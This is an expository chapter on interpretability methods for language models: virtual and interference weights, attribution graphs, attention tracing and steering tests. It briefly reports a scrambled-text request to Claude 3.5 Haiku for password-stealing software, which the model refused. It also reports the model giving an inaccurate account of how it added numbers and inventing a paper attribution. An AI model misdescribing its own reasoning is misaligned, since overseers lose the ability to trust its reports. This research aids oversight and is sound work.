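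$$f_S \times A \times (e_T^\top W_{OV}\, d_S).$$

The bracket is again fixed. For a head that copies, it should be large when it connects a feature for "Sally" to a feature that makes the model say "Sally", and small when it connects the "Sally" feature to a feature for saying another name. But the proportion $A$ changes from text to text. If the bracket equals 2 and S fires at 1.5, the contribution is 1.2 when the head gives S's token 40% of its attention and only 0.15 when it gives 5%. A table of the fixed parts would therefore be hard to use without knowing where each head attends.

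A path between two features can also pass through several heads in sequence. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads in each attention module or bypass them all, which gives 13 options. Between two features ten layers apart, there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible paths, and the virtual weight covers only the direct one, which bypasses every head. The edges of an attribution graph, explained in the next section, include the paths through attention as well as the direct path, but only for a single prompt.

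Features also help determine where a head attends. This depends on a query from one token and a key from another, so features influence it in pairs, one on each token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, describes a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of these pairs.

The route through other features is simpler in principle because each step has its own virtual weight. But multiplying these weights is not enough, because the feature in between has a threshold. If that feature stays below its threshold, it passes on none of S's contribution.

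Looking at the direct route alone can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer small enough for them to calculate all its virtual weights. One of its features fires strongly only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of computer code that list declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which makes the feature look like a position detector. The weight from the line-break token is only slightly positive, and the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative.

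The attention route explains the discrepancy. Attention also brings in information about position, which almost exactly cancels the direct input, so position makes little difference. Attention to code tokens such as "public" activates the feature. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the negative direct weights prevent the feature from firing strongly on the other whitespace. Looking only for large positive virtual weights would have missed both the input from attention and the effect of the negative weights.

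### Interference weights

Many virtual weights mean very little, even on the direct route. The virtual weight between two features is exactly zero only if the decoder vector of one is at right angles to the encoder vector of the other, and the residual stream has too few dimensions for most pairs to meet that condition. A transcoder with 30 million features has up to about 450 trillion pairs, and nearly all of them have a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs whose features never fire on the same token.

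In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, the overlap between the arrows gives red a virtual weight of −0.5 on green, although the two colours are unrelated. Researchers call a weight an interference weight if, like this one, it doesn't help the network on real inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into the problem when they ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature in an 18-layer language model by the size of the virtual weight. Some of the strongest linked it to another feature for saying the name of a game and to one for the sport ultimate frisbee, but many others linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

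To see whether this feature was unusual, the researchers sampled 1,000 features equally from all layers and checked which pairs ever fired together across about 150 million tokens. Many of the smallest virtual weights connected features that never fired together. More surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers called this suggestive but not conclusive, because a pair might fire together on text outside the sample. Large negative weights between such pairs are harder to interpret, because the weight itself may be what stops the second feature from firing alongside the first.

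### A toy model with known connections

In a real language model, nobody knows which connections training was supposed to produce. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore studied networks for which they had chosen the right answer themselves. They began with the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose output can be written as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

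so the grid $U = W^\top W$ contains the virtual weight from every input feature to every output feature. The network's task is to return each feature unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all others. For the three colours, the grid is instead

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ones on the diagonal are real weights, and everything else is interference.

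In one experiment, a network represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. This gives a grid of 10,000 virtual weights. The task needs only 100 of them, the real weights, and the rest are interference weights. When the network was trained twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but an interference weight in one network did not predict the corresponding weight in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights still did not agree. This makes sense because the task determines the real weights, while the interference weights depend on how the features happened to fit into the available space.

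If real weights were always the larger ones, researchers could simply ignore small weights. Experience with language models suggested otherwise. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, had real and apparently spurious weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model with a harder task, to compute

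$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a grid of connections that they generated at random and $v$ is a constant. They put 128 features into 16 dimensions and divided the features into eight groups. Features could connect only within their own group, and only about a tenth of those connections were present, which makes roughly 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights.

This time the real weights and the interference weights overlapped heavily in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers had searched for settings that would produce this overlap, so the experiment shows that superposition can cause the pattern seen in language models, but not how common the pattern is.

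Researchers have considered two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one. Under the other, a weight counts as real only if removing it increases the network's loss. Suppose a connection should have a weight of 1 but has 0.8. By the first definition, it contains −0.2 of interference. By the second, the whole weight is real because the network does worse without it.

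Neither definition is practical to compute for every pair of features in a large model. In a note they presented as very preliminary, Olah and colleagues therefore compared four ways to pick out real weights with less computation: by their size, their average effect, the same average with more emphasis on cases where the target is strongly active, and how often they have any effect. The results looked more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit they retained than when they counted how many real weights they found, because some real weights matter far more than others.

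The note also discusses whether interference weights can be ignored when trying to make a model safe. It describes them as likely, though not certain, to matter much less than real weights for whether a model has the intended aims. Interference weights are still part of the network, however, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong.

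### Interference in a trained language model

The toy models did not show whether training on ordinary text produces harmful connections of this kind. Turner and colleagues found one by studying how their one-layer transformer completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

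The example is persuasive because both ends of the connection are tokens, not extracted features, so the weight can't be the result of a badly trained transcoder.

To examine such weights systematically, the researchers expanded the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured two properties. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of a possible next token, the effectiveness is

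$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text.

A large weight can have little effect because of the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token. If the probability is 0.5, the factor is 0.25. If it is 0.0001, the factor is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. Other parts of the model make "utions" so unlikely that the large weight from "IN" can hardly change the outcome. That weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the connections from "IN" were ranked by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

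The size of a virtual weight is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were helpful and led to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide at the top of its range, where nearly all weights were helpful, but the middle of the range contained a mix of helpful and harmful weights.

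### Weighting connections by co-firing

One way to reduce interference is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of two-digit numbers, and most of the remaining connections made sense. A more general remedy is to check which features actually fire together. They call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source S and a target T, it is

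$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ST} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_T\, f_S]}{\mathbb{E}[f_T]} \times V_{ST}.$$

The fraction is S's average activation, weighted by how strongly T fires on each token. Multiplying it by the virtual weight gives S's typical direct contribution to T when T is active.

We can compare S with another feature, Q, in a text of four tokens. Q has a virtual weight of 3 to T but fires only on tokens where T does not.

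| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of S | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Activation of T | 1.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| S times T | 1.95 | 0 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Activation of Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q times T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For S, the fraction is $0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5$, and with a virtual weight of 1.0 the TWERA is also 1.5. For Q, the fraction is 0, so the TWERA is 0 even though Q's virtual weight is three times as large. What Q adds to T's score on the second and fourth tokens isn't enough to make T fire.

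A simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), averages S's contribution over all tokens and counts it as zero wherever T is inactive. In the example this gives 0.75. If the four tokens were in a 400-token text on which T was otherwise inactive, ERA would fall to 0.0075, while TWERA would stay at 1.5. TWERA also gives less weight to tokens on which T is barely active, where T's meaning is often less clear.

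Ranking by TWERA made the connections of the "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. The other game-name feature and the one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features disappeared. Anthropic researchers have since used such rankings to distinguish features that look alike on their feature pages.

This improvement leaves open how much the virtual weights still contribute. Features that fire on the same texts tend to have related meanings, so a ranking by co-firing alone might look sensible even if the virtual weights were random. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *“World Knowledge” in the Weights*, tested this on three image models. They multiplied each virtual weight by the share of cases in which both features fire, and used the products to pick the ten most important earlier features for each of 50 image categories. They then replaced those features'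 activations with their averages and measured how often the model still recognised the category.

| Accuracy after replacing ten features | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Chosen by virtual weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Chosen by co-firing alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Chosen by both | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

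In all three models, combining the two measures found more important features than using either alone. The virtual weights therefore contain information that co-firing does not. But the experiment removed whole features, so it is weaker evidence about whether any particular connection is real.

TWERA still depends heavily on co-firing. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the correction reorders the other connections as well as removing large interference weights. Some of these small-weight connections may be important, since a feature with large activations can have small weights. Others may rank highly mainly because two features respond to the same kind of text.

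A bigger problem is that TWERA misses inhibition when it is strong enough to stop the target from firing. Suppose a feature R has a virtual weight of −2 to T and fires at 1 on the fourth token, where T would otherwise have a score of 1.4. R lowers the score to −0.6, so T does not fire. Because R and T are never active together, their TWERA is 0, the same as for Q. If R had only weakened T, their TWERA would have been negative, revealing the connection.

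Turner and colleagues handle such cases by asking what T would have done without the connection. If $a_T$ is T's score and $f_R V_{RT}$ is R's contribution to it, the effect on T's activation is

$$\Delta f_T = f_T - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(a_T - f_R V_{RT}).$$

For the fourth token this is $0 - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(-0.6 + 2) = -1.4$ if T's threshold is below 1.4, so the inhibition is now visible. This method takes more computation than TWERA because researchers have to reapply T's threshold for each case where the source is active, instead of multiplying the virtual weight by a single average.

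### How many connections remain

Better measures may not be enough to make a whole network readable. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of their 331 million virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million weights, far more than the 2.9 million in the original model.

They also estimated how many virtual weights a perfect filter would have to keep. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of all virtual weights, or 8 million. This estimate ignores effects that appear only when many weights are removed together. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was their choice of units, and that different features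 might describe the same model with far fewer connections. Several of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, and the model's attention heads probably were too.

Another approach is to train models to have few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines transformers in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights were active under a recognisable condition, compared with almost none in ordinary models. The conditions were short Python tests on the surrounding tokens, which cannot express, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. Forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable for its size. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the small, readable circuits of such models did not always match what the models computed.

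## How one answer is traced through the features that fired

Virtual weights are the same for every input, so they cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. To explain one answer, researchers use an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the features that fired, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to the next. Ameisen and colleagues developed a widely used version by extending the method of Dunefsky and colleagues to cross-layer transcoders.

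### Replacing the MLPs without changing the answer

The researcher first runs the model on the prompt and records what happens at every layer, including the attention patterns, then replaces the MLPs with transcoder features. If nothing else changes, the result is a replacement model. It often gives different answers from the original because the features reproduce each MLP's output only approximately, and an error in one layer distorts the input to the next. With 10 million cross-layer features, the replacement for a small 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of test cases. These cases were fairly hard because the test excluded tokens the original predicted with high confidence.

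To match the original model's outputs, researchers build a local replacement model that is valid for only one prompt. At each layer and token, they subtract the features' combined output from the MLP's recorded output and add the difference back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head divides its attention among the tokens as it did when the original model ran.

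Normalisation needs similar treatment. It subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries, a linear operation, and then divides by a measure of their spread, a nonlinear one. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, explains that freezing the divisor is therefore enough.

After these changes, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the features explain the answer, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss, and would do so even if the features were useless.

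### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: features that fired, the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, error nodes, and possible next tokens. A feature that fires on two tokens gets two nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for building these graphs. It includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

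The edge from a feature S to a later feature T is

$$A_{S\to T} = f_S \times w_{S\to T},$$

where $f_S$ is S's activation and $w_{S\to T}$ is the amount by which each unit of it changes T's score. This weight covers every route from S to T that doesn't pass through another feature. For a transcoder feature with a single decoder vector, it is

$$w_{S\to T} = \sum_p e_T^\top M_p\, d_S.$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$. The direct path leaves $d_S$ unchanged and contributes the virtual weight. On a path through one attention head, $M_p$ is the head's output-value weights multiplied by its frozen attention proportion. On a path through several heads, $M_p$ is the product of the heads' factors. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into T at once, so researchers don't have to list the billions of possible paths.

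With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The edges into T, together with any constant terms such as biases, therefore add up exactly to its score. In the earlier example, S fires at 1.5 and has a weight of 1.0 to T, so its edge is 1.5. Suppose T also receives 0.4 from the starting vector of the token itself and −0.6 from another feature, U. The score is then

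$$0.4 + 1.5 - 0.6 = 1.3.$$

T has a threshold of 1.0, so it fires at 1.3. Without S, the sum would be −0.2 and T would stay silent.

T would also not fire without the 0.4 from the token, because the remaining 0.9 is below the threshold. The token's edge is only about a quarter the size of the edge from S, yet T would not fire without both. An edge therefore measures how much its source contributes to a score, which is different from the effect of removing that source.

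### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the answer. They ignore the signs of the edges and convert the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. The inputs to T have sizes 0.4, 1.5 and 0.6, so S has a share of 60%. If T in turn has a share of 50% in the score of the next token, S has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on that token by way of T. With all the shares in a grid $G$, the influence along paths of every length is

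$$B = G + G^2 + G^3 + \dots = (I - G)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose these thresholds by hand as a compromise between coverage and readability. For one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, different thresholds gave these graphs:

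| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph, with more weight on influential nodes. The rest comes from error nodes and pruned nodes, and is unexplained. In the default graph, this is 30% of the input.

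The completeness score treats each step separately. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a graph with cross-layer features had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, probably because its paths are longer. If features explain 80% of the input at each step, they explain 64% of the influence after two steps and 41% after four.

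Unusual text can produce so many error nodes that an answer can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt written with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal fired at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

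### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still contains several features that do the same job. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on the word "Digital". They differ in the contexts or capitalisation they respond to, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers therefore merged them into a supernode. The simplified diagrams in papers on circuit tracing mostly show supernodes, not single features.

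The right grouping depends on the question, and two researchers might group the same graph differently. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Newer work tries to reduce the manual labour. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by what contributes to them and what they contribute to across a set of prompts. It separates features with opposite effects on the output, even when their inputs are similar. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models instead. Its grouping method ignores each feature's layer and token, and the edges between features, but already produces useful annotations.

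### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. The graph for this answer contained several parallel paths.

One path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", where the blank stands for any digit. This activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer with varying precision. For example, a feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92. Neither the last digit nor the estimated size is enough to give the answer, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95 and in the model's final output.

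The lookup features are there because a sum feature can't be built in one step. A feature's score is a weighted sum. If information about the two numbers arrives separately, the score for $a + b$ is one amount that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$. It follows that

$$\text{score}(1{+}4) + \text{score}(2{+}3) = \text{score}(1{+}3) + \text{score}(2{+}4),$$

since both sides contain the same four amounts. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both scores on the left must be above its threshold. At least one score on the right must then be above it too, and the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6.

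A lookup feature avoids the problem because it responds to a combination of inputs instead of their sum. If a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 each add 1 to its score, and its threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both are present. A feature for sums ending in 5 can then take input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and similar lookup features, any one of which may be enough to activate it. The same restriction applies to the original model's neurons, so the intermediate step isn't just a by-product of the transcoder.

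To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features' activations in the original model. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened while the estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the nineties and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Both results support the idea that the model computes the last digit and the size separately, but the exact digits are hard to explain.

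Other interventions gave similar results. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Reversing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. The changes in the model's answers are the most useful evidence, because some of the effects on later features follow almost automatically from how researchers intervene.

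When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of lookup and sum features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

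### The same circuit on other problems

The graph for 36 + 59 shows one run of the model. To see how the features behave across many problems, Ameisen and colleagues used the same 10,000 addition problems they had used to check labels. They plotted which problems made each feature fire on the "=" token, with one of the two added numbers on each axis. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid.

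The researchers then took the features that were active on at least ten of the problems and examined the virtual weights between them. The same arrangement appeared across the whole set. Features that detect one of the numbers lead to lookup features, which lead to sum features, and these combine into more precise sum features. Some lookup features also promote output tokens directly. For instance, the "_6 + _9" feature promotes tokens that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

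The researchers found similar but less precise features in the 18-layer model, which got 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit was not entirely tidy, since one feature promoted "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses these features when it hasn't been asked to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that "_6 + _9" fires just before the year in some academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict 1995. The volume number ends in 6, and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, ends in 9, so the year should end in 5. When the researchers replaced this lookup feature with one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model also uses these features for intermediate results. On the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the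 model towards saying 9, but they also help activate features that lead to the correct answer, 27.

An attempt to repeat the method on another arithmetic task had more mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the small model GPT-2, in which earlier researchers had found neurons that make the model predict an end year for a war that is later than its start year. Goodfire built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then tested its most influential features on about 100 other start years. One feature promoted two-digit endings above 12, as it should for 1711, but it did much the same for other start years and could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another worked only when the last two digits of the start year were between 06 and 14. Both features are useful for the original prompt, but a researcher who saw only that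 graph might wrongly conclude that each can compare any two years.

### Why a head attended to one word and not another

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges exact, but the graph then leaves out how those patterns were formed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows that attention heads copied the name but not why they attended to it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options without explaining how the model selected the correct option.

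In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to fill this gap. If a sparse autoencoder expresses the residual stream at the query token and the key token as a sum of features, a head's attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{attention score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

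Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of features on the query token and the key token, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder vectors, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If a query feature fires at 2, a key feature fires at 1.5 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 1.5 to the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 such pairs, so researchers start with the largest.

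Researchers also have to know which attention heads to examine. An edge between distant layers can run through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through only one head at a time, which lets the researchers calculate each head's share. The disadvantage is that the edges have to pass through the original MLPs again, so the edges are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the one studied.

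For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method revealed two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because query-side features for a first name match key-side features for a title before a name. These heads help activate features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because its features mark it as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of the most important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

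The method also showed that checking an answer can work differently from computing one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers yes, certain heads attend from the colour to "banana" because the two fit together. Other heads do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares, as they had expected. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They use a feature for numbers that are five apart, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum.

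These attributions explain a head's scores but not the full attention pattern, because tokens compete for attention. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowers the scores of the others. The method can calculate these negative contributions, but researchers still have to look for them by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that features for a correct answer increase attention to the right option, but error nodes hid much of how the model had identified that option.

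Another approach replaces the attention heads too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) divides attention into many small units called Lorsa heads, few of which are active at once. In a two-layer model with its attention and MLPs replaced, the method recovered a clear induction circuit, though the model was too limited to show much else. By April 2026, the group OpenMOSS had combined Lorsa with transcoders in larger models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could build such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. The graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the pairs of features that make each of these nodes attend where it does.

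Simplifying attention in the model itself may also help. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes extra training that makes a model attend to fewer tokens while keeping its performance. In a four-layer model that adds two-digit numbers, this training produced a circuit that people could read from the attention patterns. But the circuit explains the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

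### Features that matter because they stayed silent

A feature that doesn't fire contributes nothing to any later score, so by default it doesn't appear in an attribution graph, even though its inactivity may be the reason for an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologised that it didn't know for Batkin.

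In the Batkin graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so declining to answer seems to be the model's default. In the Jordan prompt, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. A graph for "Basketball" that includes only active features would leave out any of these that had been turned off, so it would not show part of the reason the model answered.

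The researchers found the connection by comparing the two prompts. This method, which uses contrasting pairs, has three steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the respect of interest, such as a known and an unknown name.
2. Collect the features that are active on at least one of them.
3. Add the features that are silent on one prompt to its graph, and calculate what raises or lowers their scores.

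Interventions mostly supported the result. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

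This mechanism may still explain some of the model's errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

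Contrasting pairs work only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more generally for silent features that would fire if a single active feature were removed. In the earlier example, T would qualify on the fourth token, where only R's inhibition keeps it silent.

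## Testing whether a firing feature does what its label says

A feature's label usually describes when the feature fires. An attribution graph adds an estimate of what the firing leads to, but this estimate comes from a replacement model built from the same features. To find out whether a feature matters in the original model, researchers change its activation there and see how the output changes.

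### Ablation and steering

Suppose a feature with decoder vector $d_i$ fires at $f_i$. If researchers multiply its activation by a factor $M$, the activations $x$ that it helps to reconstruct become

$$x' = x + (M-1)\,f_i\,d_i.$$

Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation. Any other change is called steering. A factor above 1 strengthens the feature's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it, as in the experiments on addition. Multiplying cannot activate an inactive feature, because its $f_i$ is zero, so researchers sometimes add $c\,d_i$ instead, choosing the strength $c$.

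In the earlier example, where S adds 1.5 to T's score, ablating S lowers the score from 1.3 to −0.2 and reversing S lowers it to −1.7, so T stops firing in both cases.

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a feature. Strengthening the feature tests whether more of it is enough to produce a behaviour. Both give better evidence than watching the feature fire, but they support only limited conclusions. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal. If the activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, we know only that refusal can be read from that layer. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested, but they may not be its only cause. The effect also may not carry over to new jailbreaks,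 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

### Redundant features and unnatural activations

An ablation can fail to show an effect because another feature does the same job. Suppose S and V each add 1.5 to T's score, bringing it to 2.8, and T's threshold is 1.0. Removing either S or V lowers the score to 1.3, so T still fires. Removing both lowers it to −0.2, and T does not fire. Someone who ablated one feature at a time and checked only whether T fired would wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered.

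Partly for this reason, Ameisen and colleagues usually intervene on whole groups of features. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's output, so they had to push the activations below zero. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the relevant mechanisms, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph.

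Strong steering can push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so the effects may have little to do with the feature's normal role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for such problems in small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They tried a range of strengths and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions, whereas researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength.

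One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the assistant said it had no personal thoughts or emotions, so researchers labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. The residual stream vector had an average length of about 1,577, so a strength of 500 adds a vector about a third as long.

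| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

A feature that produces disclaimers should not make them rarer when it is strengthened. At a steering strength of +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The standard check for broken text found no problems, but it detects only very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row. A stricter test of repeated phrases and varied vocabulary found only 12 of the 96 answers intact, compared with 89 without steering. The contemplative voice may therefore be partly a result of steering damaging the model's output.

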